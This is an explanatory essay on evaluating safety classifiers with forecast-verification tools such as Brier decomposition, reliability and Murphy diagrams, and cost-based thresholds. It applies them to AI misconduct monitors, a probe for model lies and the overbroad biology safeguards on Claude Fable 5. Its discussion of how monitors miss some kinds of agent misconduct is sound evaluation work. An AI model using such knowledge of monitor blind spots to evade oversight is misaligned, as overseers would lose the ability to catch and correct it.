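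Glenn Brier, the meteorologist who later introduced the Brier score, warned in 1948 that "the search for and insistence upon a single index" can cause confusion. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) quotes his warning and presents Murphy and Winkler's work on the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes as the alternative. The joint distribution contains everything about how forecasts and outcomes correspond, apart from their order in time. Any other measure of that correspondence summarizes the distribution, so evaluators should start from the distribution and summarize only as far as their purpose allows.

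### What average errors hid in 590 forecasts

Brooks and Doswell tested this advice on 590 forecasts of the next day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. They compared human forecasters at the local National Weather Service office with two statistical systems, LFM and NGM (named after the weather models that supply their data), and with the average of the two. The table gives the mean absolute error in degrees Fahrenheit, first for all days, then for days when the temperature changed by a moderate or large amount.

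| Change from the previous day | Days | LFM | NGM | Average of both | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 590 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Cooling of 3 to 17°F | 139 | 3.63 | 3.30 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Warming of 3 to 17°F | 219 | 3.20 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 2.64 |
| Cooling of 18°F or more | 30 | 7.43 | 6.13 | 6.80 | 5.13 |
| Warming of 18°F or more | 12 | 5.75 | 3.83 | 4.83 | 4.75 |

Across all days, the humans beat the averaged forecast by a quarter of a degree, which few users would notice. The other rows show that the humans were worse than the averaged forecast at predicting moderate cooling, better at moderate warming and much better at severe cooling. On the 42 days with large changes, they underestimated the change by more than 12°F only once, while each automated forecast did so five or six times. Most of the humans' advantage may therefore have come from about five days out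 of 590.

The breakdown also suggested ways to improve the forecasts. The human forecasts were 0.49°F too warm on average, and subtracting this bias reduced their error on moderate cooling to 3.19, the same as the averaged forecast. When NGM predicted cooling of about 5°F, the temperature stayed roughly the same on 71 of 134 days, so a forecaster who knew this could have corrected for it. LFM predicted changes of about 20°F or more on only 21 days, although 42 such changes occurred. Overall averages don't show these patterns, and the choice of average changes which system looks better. LFM had the smaller mean absolute error, but NGM had the smaller root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight.

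These results come from one city and one type of forecast, and the last row of the table has only 12 days. Brooks and Doswell warn that a more detailed evaluation rests on fewer cases at each point. Their work also shows that the joint distribution of one forecaster's predictions and outcomes can miss some patterns. When NGM predicted temperatures 2 to 4°F lower than LFM did, the human forecasts had a root-mean-square error about 20% smaller than the averaged forecast's. When NGM was 1 to 4°F higher, the human error was 5 to 10% larger. To find this pattern, Brooks and Doswell had to record how far NGM and LFM disagreed, which that distribution does not include.

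The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns in its guide that pooling unlike cases can hide variations in performance. Feng and colleagues' guard model caught most of one kind of misconduct and none of another, but it would look mediocre in a pooled table of scores and outcomes. Reporting the joint distribution would have revealed the difference only if the table also recorded the kind of misconduct.

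### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, applied their approach to the National Weather Service's rain forecasts. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated but fell somewhat short in refinement, resolution and discrimination, which a report of calibration alone would have missed.

A classifier that gives every exchange a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A classifier that gives every harmful exchange a score of 0.3 and every harmless one a score of 0.2 has the opposite problem. Its AUROC is 1, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because every exchange with a score of 0.3 is harmful and none with a score of 0.2 is. An operator who reads the scores as probabilities and blocks every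 exchange that is more likely than not to be harmful would block nothing.

Calibrated forecasters can still differ in refinement, which DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) define in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. A calibrated forecaster A is *at least as refined* as a calibrated forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B's by merging those forecasts or adding randomness to them. In the example of 1,000 exchanges, with the three scores corrected to 0.01, 0.20 and 0.84, merging the top two groups gives 200 exchanges a common score of 0.36, their harm rate. Nobody can recover the original scores from the merged ones alone, so the three-score classifier is more refined. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the same probability, and the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

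This definition does not rank some pairs of classifiers, including A and B from the previous section, which both have an AUROC of 0.895. At a base rate of 8%, their calibrated scores would be as follows.

| Classifier | High score | Share of cases with it | Low score | Share of cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 7.3% | 1.7% | 92.7% |
| B | 30% | 26.3% | 0.1% | 73.7% |

Mixing A's scores can only produce values between 1.7% and 87%, so it can't reproduce B's 0.1%. Mixing B's scores can't reproduce A's 87% either. Each classifier provides information that the other lacks, with A giving stronger evidence of harm and B giving stronger evidence of harmlessness. Ranking the two with a single number therefore requires a further choice about what matters more.

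DeGroot and Fienberg make that choice with a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report the probability they believe. They prove that any such rule splits into one part for calibration and another for refinement. Examples include the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

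In *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) objects that refinement measures the evidence rather than the forecaster. Suppose two forecasters see the same air pressure reading, and rain follows that reading 70% of the time. If one of them forecasts a 100% chance of rain, that forecaster is miscalibrated, not more refined. Two calibrated forecasters with the same evidence must therefore give the same forecast, so their refinement can differ only if their evidence differs.

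This argument assumes that a forecaster never gives the same forecast for different evidence. A probe violates that assumption because it reduces thousands of activations to one number, and two probes on the same activations can discard different information. Refinement can therefore measure how well a classifier uses its input. The argument still suggests that once a developer has extracted all the relevant information from a monitor's input, only new input, such as the agent's reasoning, can improve refinement.

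### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

The Joint Working Group credits Murphy with a split of the Brier score into three terms, published in 1973. It takes two steps. Consider all the exchanges with one score f, and let h be the share of them that are harmful. A harmful exchange contributes (1 − f)² to the Brier score and a harmless one contributes f², so the average within the group is

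h(1 − f)² + (1 − h)f² = (f − h)² + h(1 − h)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the score and the harm rate. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains even if the score equals the harm rate. Averaging each term over all groups, weighted by each group's share of exchanges, gives the calibration and refinement parts of DeGroot and Fienberg's decomposition.

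The second step compares the groups with the base rate π. The variance of all outcomes together is π(1 − π). It equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

π(1 − π) = average of h(1 − h) + average of (h − π)²

Solving for the average of h(1 − h) and substituting it into the first result gives

Brier score = average of (f − h)² − average of (h − π)² + π(1 − π)

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' harm rates lie from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so a classifier's developer cannot change it. The table shows the calculation of the first two terms for the original example.

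| Score (f) | Share of exchanges | Harm rate (h) | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 × 0.04² = 0.0013 | 0.80 × 0.07² = 0.0039 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 × 0.20² = 0.0060 | 0.15 × 0.12² = 0.0022 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 × 0.06² = 0.0002 | 0.05 × 0.76² = 0.0289 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.0075 | 0.0350 |

Uncertainty is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the Brier score is 0.0075 − 0.0350 + 0.0736 = 0.0461. About 80% of the miscalibration comes from the middle group. More than 80% of the resolution comes from the top group, which holds only 5% of exchanges.

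Recalibrating the scores removes the reliability term and lowers the Brier score to 0.0386, while the AUROC stays at 0.913. A developer who tracked only the AUROC would miss this improvement, and one who tracked only the Brier score would see it but could not tell whether the classifier had become better at separating harmful from harmless exchanges.

The Brier score can also mislead when reported alone. The classifier that gives 0.3 to every harmful exchange and 0.2 to every harmless one has a Brier score of 0.0760 at this base rate, slightly worse than the useless constant's 0.0736. It scores badly because its reliability term is 0.0760, even though its resolution is 0.0736, the highest possible at this base rate. Changing its 0.3 to 1 and its 0.2 to 0 would make it perfect, but no relabeling would improve the constant. The Joint Working Group adds that when events are rare, a forecaster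 can easily get a good Brier score without skill. At a base rate of 1%, for example, the constant forecaster would score 0.0099.

Most analysts sort continuous scores into bins first, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast real events, divides each agent's 350 predictions into ten bins of equal width. Its totals differ from the directly computed Brier score by up to about 0.002 because predictions vary within a bin. That error would be small for most purposes, but it is more than a quarter of the reliability term in the example.

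### Three diagrams for three attributes

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) turns the framework into a standard set of three diagrams, one each for calibration, discrimination and overall performance.

The *reliability diagram* plots the harm rate at each score against the score. A calibrated classifier's curve lies on the diagonal. In the example, all three points lie below it because every score is too high. When scores are binned, the shape of the curve depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote an earlier paper's complaint that this freedom "enables the analyst to fudge results". The expected calibration error has the same weakness.

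They replace the bins with *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting harm rates that never fall as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbors whenever a higher score has a lower harm rate. Suppose six exchanges, in order of score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means harmful. The third outcome is lower than the second, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a harm rate of 1/2. The fourth was also harmless, so it joins the group and the rate falls to 1/3. The estimated harm rates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The data determine the groups, so nobody has to choose a bin width, although with so few cases the result could easily be chance.

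The same fit splits the average score under any proper scoring rule into three parts, which always add up exactly. *Miscalibration* is how much the average score improves when the fitted harm rates replace the original scores. *Discrimination*, in this split, is how much better the fitted rates perform than a constant forecast of the base rate. When the harm rates already rise with the score, as in the example of 1,000 exchanges, miscalibration and discrimination for the Brier score equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

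The second diagram is the ROC curve, which Dimitriadis and colleagues draw from the fitted harm rates to make it concave. The fit assumes that higher scores mean more harm. The probe of Moustafa and colleagues breaks this assumption because its scores ran in the wrong direction on one kind of lie. Isotonic regression would merge most or all of those scores into one group and show almost no discrimination, whereas the ordinary AUROC is far below 0.5, which shows that the scores do separate lies from honest statements. Evaluators should therefore also look at the raw ROC curve.

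The third diagram, the *Murphy diagram*, shows performance at every threshold θ between 0 and 1. The analyst reads the scores as probabilities and flags every case above θ. Each false alarm gets a penalty of 2θ and each miss gets a penalty of 2(1 − θ). These penalties reflect how much an operator minds each kind of mistake, and the curve shows the average penalty per case. At θ = 0.5 both penalties are 1, so the height of the curve is the share of wrong verdicts. In the example this is 0.046, from 8 false alarms and 38 misses in 1,000 exchanges. The area under the curve equals the Brier score, 0.0461.

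If one classifier's Murphy curve is never higher than another's, the first classifier is at least as good under every proper scoring rule, because the average score under each rule is a weighted average of the curve's heights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) extends the three-part split to Murphy curves.

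The Murphy diagram shows at which thresholds miscalibration increases the average loss. Suppose an operator wants to block every exchange with more than a 30% chance of harm. With the example's original scores, the operator also blocks the middle group, which has a score of 0.4 but a harm rate of only 20%, and the average loss is 0.088. After recalibration, the operator no longer blocks that group, and the loss falls to 0.058. At a threshold of 0.5, recalibration doesn't change the loss, because the same exchanges exceed the threshold either way.

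### When rankings disagree

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the diagrams to forecasts of solar flares on 577 days, 30.3% of which had a flare. The table splits the Brier scores of four forecasting services into components. Uncertainty is 0.211 for all four. The last column gives the Brier score each service would have had on these days with perfect recalibration, which is uncertainty minus discrimination.

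| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

NOAA is best on every measure, but the order of the others depends on the measure. MCSTAT has the worst Brier score, though almost all of its disadvantage against SIDC is miscalibration, which recalibration can repair. ASSA is well calibrated but separates the days poorly, and recalibration cannot improve that separation. The logarithmic score ranks ASSA last instead, with an infinite penalty, because ASSA gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred. In the Murphy diagram, MCSTAT is better than ASSA at thresholds up to about 0.30 and worse above 0.50.

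The three diagrams become unreadable with dozens of forecasters, so Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster as a single point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical. Points on the diagonal have the same Brier score as the constant forecast, and points above it are better. The example classifier would be at (0.0075, 0.0350), well above the diagonal, and recalibration would move it straight left to the vertical axis. The classifier that separates perfectly with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 would be at (0.0760, 0.0736), just below the diagonal but near the top of the plot, so a developer could see that it was worth recalibrating.

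They tested the plot on a contest to predict which of 1,103 families would face eviction, with up to 169 entries and a base rate of 5.9%. The organizers' benchmark models clustered near the origin, which means they were well calibrated but had little discrimination. Many teams beat them by small margins. The plot showed that several teams had much better discrimination, but miscalibration cancelled most of that advantage.

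Dimitriadis and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves do. The ROC curves of classifiers A and B cross once. When their scores are calibrated for a base rate of 8%, their Murphy curves also cross once, at a threshold of 0.08. B has the lower average loss below that threshold and A above it. The Brier score, which averages over all thresholds, is 0.024 for A and 0.056 for B, although their AUROCs are equal.

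If the ROC curves of two calibrated classifiers never cross, the one with the higher curve is also more refined and at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Both classifiers must be calibrated for the theorem to hold. For instance, the example classifier and its recalibrated version have identical ROC curves but different Murphy curves.

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score, multiplied by the odds of harm before seeing the score, gives the odds of harm at that score. For a calibrated classifier, the ROC curve and the base rate therefore determine the whole joint distribution, which partly supports the defenders of ranking measures. But evaluators must report the full curve, not just the area under it, and most developers of safety classifiers do not claim that their classifiers are calibrated.

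### Use in AI safety so far

Evaluations that apply the whole framework to an AI safety classifier seem to be rare. Most evaluations summarize p(f | x) with the AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, or both, as Bajwa and Poesio do. Guo and colleagues compared Jev's average probability with the share of failures on each benchmark, which is a coarse check of calibration. Anthropic's month-long trial of its refusal classifier covered only p(f).

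Reports on yes-or-no monitors come closest to giving the full joint distribution, because recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate are enough to determine it. Anthropic's first test of the monitor in Claude Code provides estimates of the first two, if the ordinary actions were harmless. In 1884, Finley published enough data on his tornado forecasts for critics to fill in all four cells of the table of forecasts and outcomes.

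Other work on AI has borrowed different parts. *Foresight Arena* applies Murphy's three terms to agents that forecast events, not to classifiers that detect harm. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses the Brier score and another proper scoring rule to check at runtime whether a model's predictions still match its environment. The method gives a range for the average score that holds at every step with a chosen probability.

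Part of the explanation may be historical. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, observe that these three branches of classifier evaluation developed largely in isolation, with separate literatures and no common mathematical language. Convenience also matters. The Joint Working Group says the main disadvantage of the distributions approach is that its results are hard to condense into one number, and Dimitriadis and colleagues accept that contests and leaderboards need such a number.

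Leaderboard organizers can still rank classifiers by one number while publishing a file with the score and outcome of every test case. Readers could then compute the AUROC, the recall at any false-positive rate and the three terms of the Brier score, and draw all three diagrams, without running the classifier again. A third column for the kind of misconduct would let them check whether a classifier that does well on average does poorly on some kinds.

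## The case for judging classifiers by the cost of their decisions

A company that has every score and outcome still has to decide which classifier to run and where to set its threshold. Murphy distinguished a forecast's *quality*, which is how closely it matches what happens, from its *value*, which is how much better off people are for using it. A high-quality forecast has no value to someone who would act the same way without it, while a mediocre one can be very valuable to someone whose decision it changes. People who judge classifiers by their decisions hold that value is what matters, so they compare classifiers by the losses their mistakes cause.

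*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for machine learning in general. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences and AUROC at the third, which covers health. Researchers rarely used the Brier score or the logarithmic score, which Flores and colleagues consider better suited to most real decisions.

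### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that blocking an exchange costs 3 units, whether or not it is harmful, and that letting a harmful exchange through costs 100. Even a perfect classifier would cost 3 units for each harmful exchange it blocked, so only the extra cost of mistakes matters. A false alarm adds 3 units, and a miss adds 97, because it costs 100 where blocking would have cost 3. Flores and colleagues trace this kind of model to the meteorologist Anders Ångström, who published it in 1922.

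Write a for the extra cost of a false alarm, m for the extra cost of a miss, and p for the probability that an exchange is harmful. Blocking the exchange has an expected extra cost of (1 − p)a, and allowing it has an expected extra cost of pm. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > a / m

Blocking and allowing an exchange have the same expected cost when the probability of harm is θ = a / (a + m), or equivalently when θ / (1 − θ) = a / m. If a false alarm costs a = 3 and a miss costs m = 97, θ is 0.03, and the operator should block every exchange with more than a 3% chance of harm. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either mistake, but someone has to judge that a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

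The rule requires a probability, and the raw scores in the example of 1,000 exchanges are too high to be used as probabilities. All three exceed the threshold of 0.03, so an operator who used them would block every exchange. With the recalibrated scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.84, the operator allows the lowest group and blocks the other two. The table gives the cost of each possible threshold.

| Exchanges blocked | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
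|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 7,760 |
| Raw score of 0.9 | 8 | 38 | 3,710 |
| Raw score of 0.4 or 0.9 | 128 | 8 | 1,160 |
| All | 920 | 0 | 2,760 |

The raw and recalibrated scores have the same AUROC, but trusting the raw scores costs 2,760 and trusting the recalibrated ones costs 1,160. Precision is also a poor guide. Blocking only exchanges with a raw score of 0.9 gives 84% precision, but at these costs it is worse than blocking everything.

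An operator with enough outcome data could skip recalibration, fill in the table and choose the row with the lowest cost. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the scores.

Companies that set thresholds in other ways still commit themselves to a view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. An operator who blocks only the top group in the example lets 30 harmful exchanges through to spare 120 harmless ones. That makes sense only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

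The rule also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. This is usually true of automatic blocking but often not of human review. If reviewers have time for only 50 agent runs a day, they should read the 50 with the highest scores, whatever the exact costs. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall among the top cases when the quota is known, and ranking measures such as the AUROC when it is not. The cost-based view therefore allows single-number measures when a quota limits decisions, but not as a general standard.

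### Reading a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram repeats the cost calculation for every θ between 0 and 1. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues named the diagram in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). The penalty is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a miss. At θ = 0.03, these penalties are 0.06 and 1.94, which have the same ratio as 3 and 97. With these penalties, the total costs of 2,760 and 1,160 become heights of 0.0552 and 0.0232 when averaged over 1,000 exchanges. The table gives the heights at several values of θ.

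| θ | False alarms as costly as one miss | Height with raw scores | Height with recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| 0.03 | 32 | 0.0552 | 0.0232 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.0880 | 0.0580 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0460 | 0.0460 |
| 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.0238 | 0.0208 |

The left side of the diagram, where θ is low, is for readers mainly concerned about misses, and the right side is for those mainly concerned about false alarms. The choice of classifier matters at values of θ where there is a gap between the two curves. Where the curves coincide, both sets of scores lead to the same decisions. Heights are comparable only at the same θ, because the penalties change with θ.

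Two simple policies are benchmarks for the classifier. In this example, flagging everything has a height of 1.84θ and flagging nothing has a height of 0.16(1 − θ). At θ = 0.87, flagging nothing gives 0.0208, so an operator with that θ would do better to switch the classifier off than to act on its raw scores.

Recalibration lowers the Brier score by 16%, but the Brier score gives every θ equal weight. Suppose an operator is sure only that a miss is between 19 and 99 times as costly as a false alarm, which puts θ between 0.01 and 0.05. Over that range, decisions based on the raw scores cost 2.4 times as much on average as decisions based on the recalibrated scores.

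Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over such a range. They were responding to medical statisticians who objected that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider plausible. For a biopsy decision, the relevant thresholds might run from 5% to 20%.

The AUROC also contains hidden assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues restate the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, the AUROC measures average cost when θ is drawn from the classifier's own scores. In the recalibrated example, 80% of the weight falls on θ = 0.01, 15% on 0.20 and 5% on 0.84, because those are the shares of exchanges with each score.

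Classifiers A and B both have an AUROC of 0.895, but at a base rate of 8%, the AUROC gives most weight to θ = 0.017 for A and θ = 0.001 for B. Their equal areas are therefore averages over different costs, although an operator's costs don't depend on which classifier is running. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote Hand's verdict that making the costs depend on the classifier "is absurd".

### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

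Anthropic publicly made a choice of this kind on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Classifiers screened requests to the model, and when they detected a restricted topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one. At launch, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Across all topics, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

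Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company knew blocking almost all biology queries would produce many false positives, and accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic had found in testing that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a weapon maker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It had also considered holding the model back until the classifiers improved, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

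Blocking nearly every biology query implies a very low θ. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier could not tell which, blocking them all would make sense only if a miss were at least 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic does not state a ratio, but it reduced the harm of each false alarm by having another model answer, which lowers θ further and makes broad blocking easier to justify. However, developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

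*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had turned the overblocking into a running joke by August. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

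Anthropic says it narrowed the "safety margin", the band of very likely harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, and made the classifier better at telling harmless queries from those with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Narrowing the margin alone would move the classifier along its existing ROC curve, where fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Cutting false alarms sharply without that risk requires better discrimination between the two kinds of query.

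The 85% figure does not show whether recall fell. Suppose users send 10,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, meaning that Anthropic would want to block them. In the first invented table, recall stays at 98%.

| Recall unchanged | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Blocked at launch | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Blocked after the update | 98 | 1,372 | 1,470 |

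In the next table, recall falls from 98% to 60%.

| Recall reduced | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Blocked at launch | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Blocked after the update | 60 | 1,410 | 1,470 |

Fallbacks drop by exactly 85% in both tables. If recall is unchanged, the update is an improvement however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, because false alarms fall and misses do not rise. If recall falls to 60%, the update adds 38 misses and removes 8,292 false alarms, so it helps only if a miss is less than about 218 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thought a miss was 32 times as bad would welcome the update, but a company worried about a catastrophe would not, because it would put the ratio above 218.

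Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for biology research that could be misused. This supports the first table, but "generally" could mean a recall of 98% or one much lower.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the change as 85% fewer firings on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. The new figure would not settle the question of recall either, because blocks on harmless requests fall by nearly the same amount in both tables, 86% in the first and 85% in the second.

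The September announcement also says users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a change in Anthropic's policy, which now allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. Some requests that the classifier was right to block under the old policy now count as harmless, so interventions can fall even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

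The harm from a miss can also change. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become more capable in that field. When a model can do more damage, a miss does more harm and θ falls, so the previous model's threshold may be too high.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply through a verification program to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Vetting makes a given request from these users less likely to be harmful, so Anthropic can allow more of their requests without changing how bad it considers each kind of error. Later that month, Anthropic took a step it had rejected for Fable 5 and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety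 and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Disputed costs and catastrophic misses

The obvious objection to the cost-based view is that people disagree about the costs. A biologist whose work stops, a security official and an AI company could easily differ by a factor of a thousand over how many false alarms equal one miss. In the table where recall falls to 60%, they would approve the update only if they set that number below 218. The restricted averages of Flores and colleagues help when the disagreement spans a fairly narrow range, but they provide no way to choose whose range to use.

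Very large costs cause a different problem. Suppose that a miss costs 1,000,000 units and a false alarm still costs 3. Allowing the lowest group in the example would avoid 792 false alarms, saving 2,376 units, but let through eight harmful exchanges at a cost of 8,000,000. The operator should block everything, and should do the same with any classifier whose safest group has a harm rate above about three in a million. Those classifiers all result in equal costs, so the cost calculation cannot show which is better. A defender of the cost-based view can reply that this is the right answer, because none of them is good enough. But that answer depends on harm rates too low for an ordinary test set to measure.

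Misses also differ in severity. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so some of the worst requests may get low scores. If one of the eight harmful exchanges in the lowest group did 100,000 units of damage and the others did 97 each, allowing the group would do 100,679 units of damage instead of 776, though its harm rate would still be 1%. An operator who expects such attacks should compare expected damage with the cost of blocking, which requires estimating the severity of harm as well as its probability.

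A standard scoring rule still involves these judgments. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because he found the value judgment behind its infinite penalties unacceptable. An infinite penalty is easier to defend when the event is a biological attack, but it is still a judgment about how bad an error is.

The people who choose the threshold may not be harmed by both kinds of mistake. A false alarm mostly hurts the user, while a miss can hurt the public and the developer's reputation. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges users for requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, so a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier still pays for it. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these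 categories.

Classifier decisions also complicate the work of outside evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Fable 5's safeguards flagged science questions and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The evaluators had to compare models separately on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and on those that included answers from Opus 4.8.

A developer can also misjudge what its users will object to. Fable 5 originally downgraded some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic made these downgrades visible after researchers complained, and said "We made the wrong tradeoff". The dispute was more about secrecy than the threshold, but a cost estimate based only on answer quality would have missed what angered people.

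### Comparing classifiers without agreed costs

People with different costs can sometimes agree on which of two classifiers is better. If one classifier's Murphy curve is at least as low as another's at every θ, the first classifier *dominates* the second: it is at least as good for every user who acts on its scores in this way, whatever their costs. In the example, the recalibrated scores dominate the raw ones. In the solar flare data, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that NOAA's forecasts dominate ASSA's, so cautious and relaxed users should both prefer NOAA's.

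Ehm and colleagues prove that analysts can establish dominance by checking a finite number of θ values. For probability scores, the curves are straight lines between one score and the next, so analysts need only compare them on either side of each observed score. This check establishes dominance only for the cases tested, and a small gap between the curves could be due to chance. Ehm and colleagues therefore drew 95% confidence bands around the difference at each θ when they compared two wind-speed forecasts.

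Dominance would also be a practical standard for judging changes to safeguards. If Anthropic published the recall and false-positive rate of its biology classifier before and after the August update, measured on the same requests, outsiders could check whether one kind of mistake had become rarer without the other becoming more common. If so, they could call the update an improvement without knowing how much weight the company gives to preventing a biological attack.

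This standard doesn't answer every objection about costs. Dominance counts all misses as equal, so a classifier with fewer misses could still let through the most dangerous request. It also averages over users, so an update could reduce false alarms overall while leaving professional biologists as restricted as before.

In many pairs of classifiers, neither is better at every cost ratio. The curves of ASSA and MCSTAT cross, as do those of A and B. Even then, people choosing between the two need to agree only on which side of the crossing their costs lie. At a base rate of 8%, the curves for the calibrated versions of A and B cross at θ = 0.08, where a miss is 11.5 times as costly as a false alarm. Someone who puts the ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 500 would both choose B.

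The crossing point depends on the base rate as well as on the classifiers. B's recall and false-positive rate are both 19 percentage points higher than A's, so the extra costs and savings balance when θ equals the base rate. If only one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the curves would cross where a miss is 999 times as costly as a false alarm, and the same two people would both choose A.

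## Whether results at benchmark base rates say anything about deployment

The makers of a test set choose how many harmful cases to include, and the share is often far higher than in real traffic. Suppose the refusal classifier in the example of 1,000 exchanges moves to a service where 0.1% of exchanges are harmful instead of 8%, and the mix of scores within each group, harmful and harmless, stays the same.

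| Score (f) | Share harmful at a base rate of 8% | Share harmful at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 5.7% |

The AUROC is still 0.913, and recall and the false-positive rate are the same at every threshold. But precision and calibration depend on the population as well as the classifier. Precision at a threshold of 0.9 falls from 84% to 5.7%. Calibration fails too: if the developers had corrected the scores to 0.01, 0.20 and 0.84 for the first service, the Brier score on the second would be 0.0118, about twelve times that of a classifier that always gives 0.001.

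A base rate of 0.1% is realistic for some classifiers. In Anthropic's month-long trial, its refusal classifier flagged 0.05% of queries. If the classifier caught at least half of the harmful queries, at most 0.1% of all queries were harmful.

An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the scores without new labels. As with flags, the odds of harm at a given score are proportional to the odds before seeing the score, which have fallen from 80/920 to 1/999, a factor of about 87. Dividing the odds at every score by 87 turns a probability of 84% into 5.7% and 20% into 0.3%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction for medical classifiers. The correction shifts every log-odds by the same amount, so any error in the original log-odds stays the same size.

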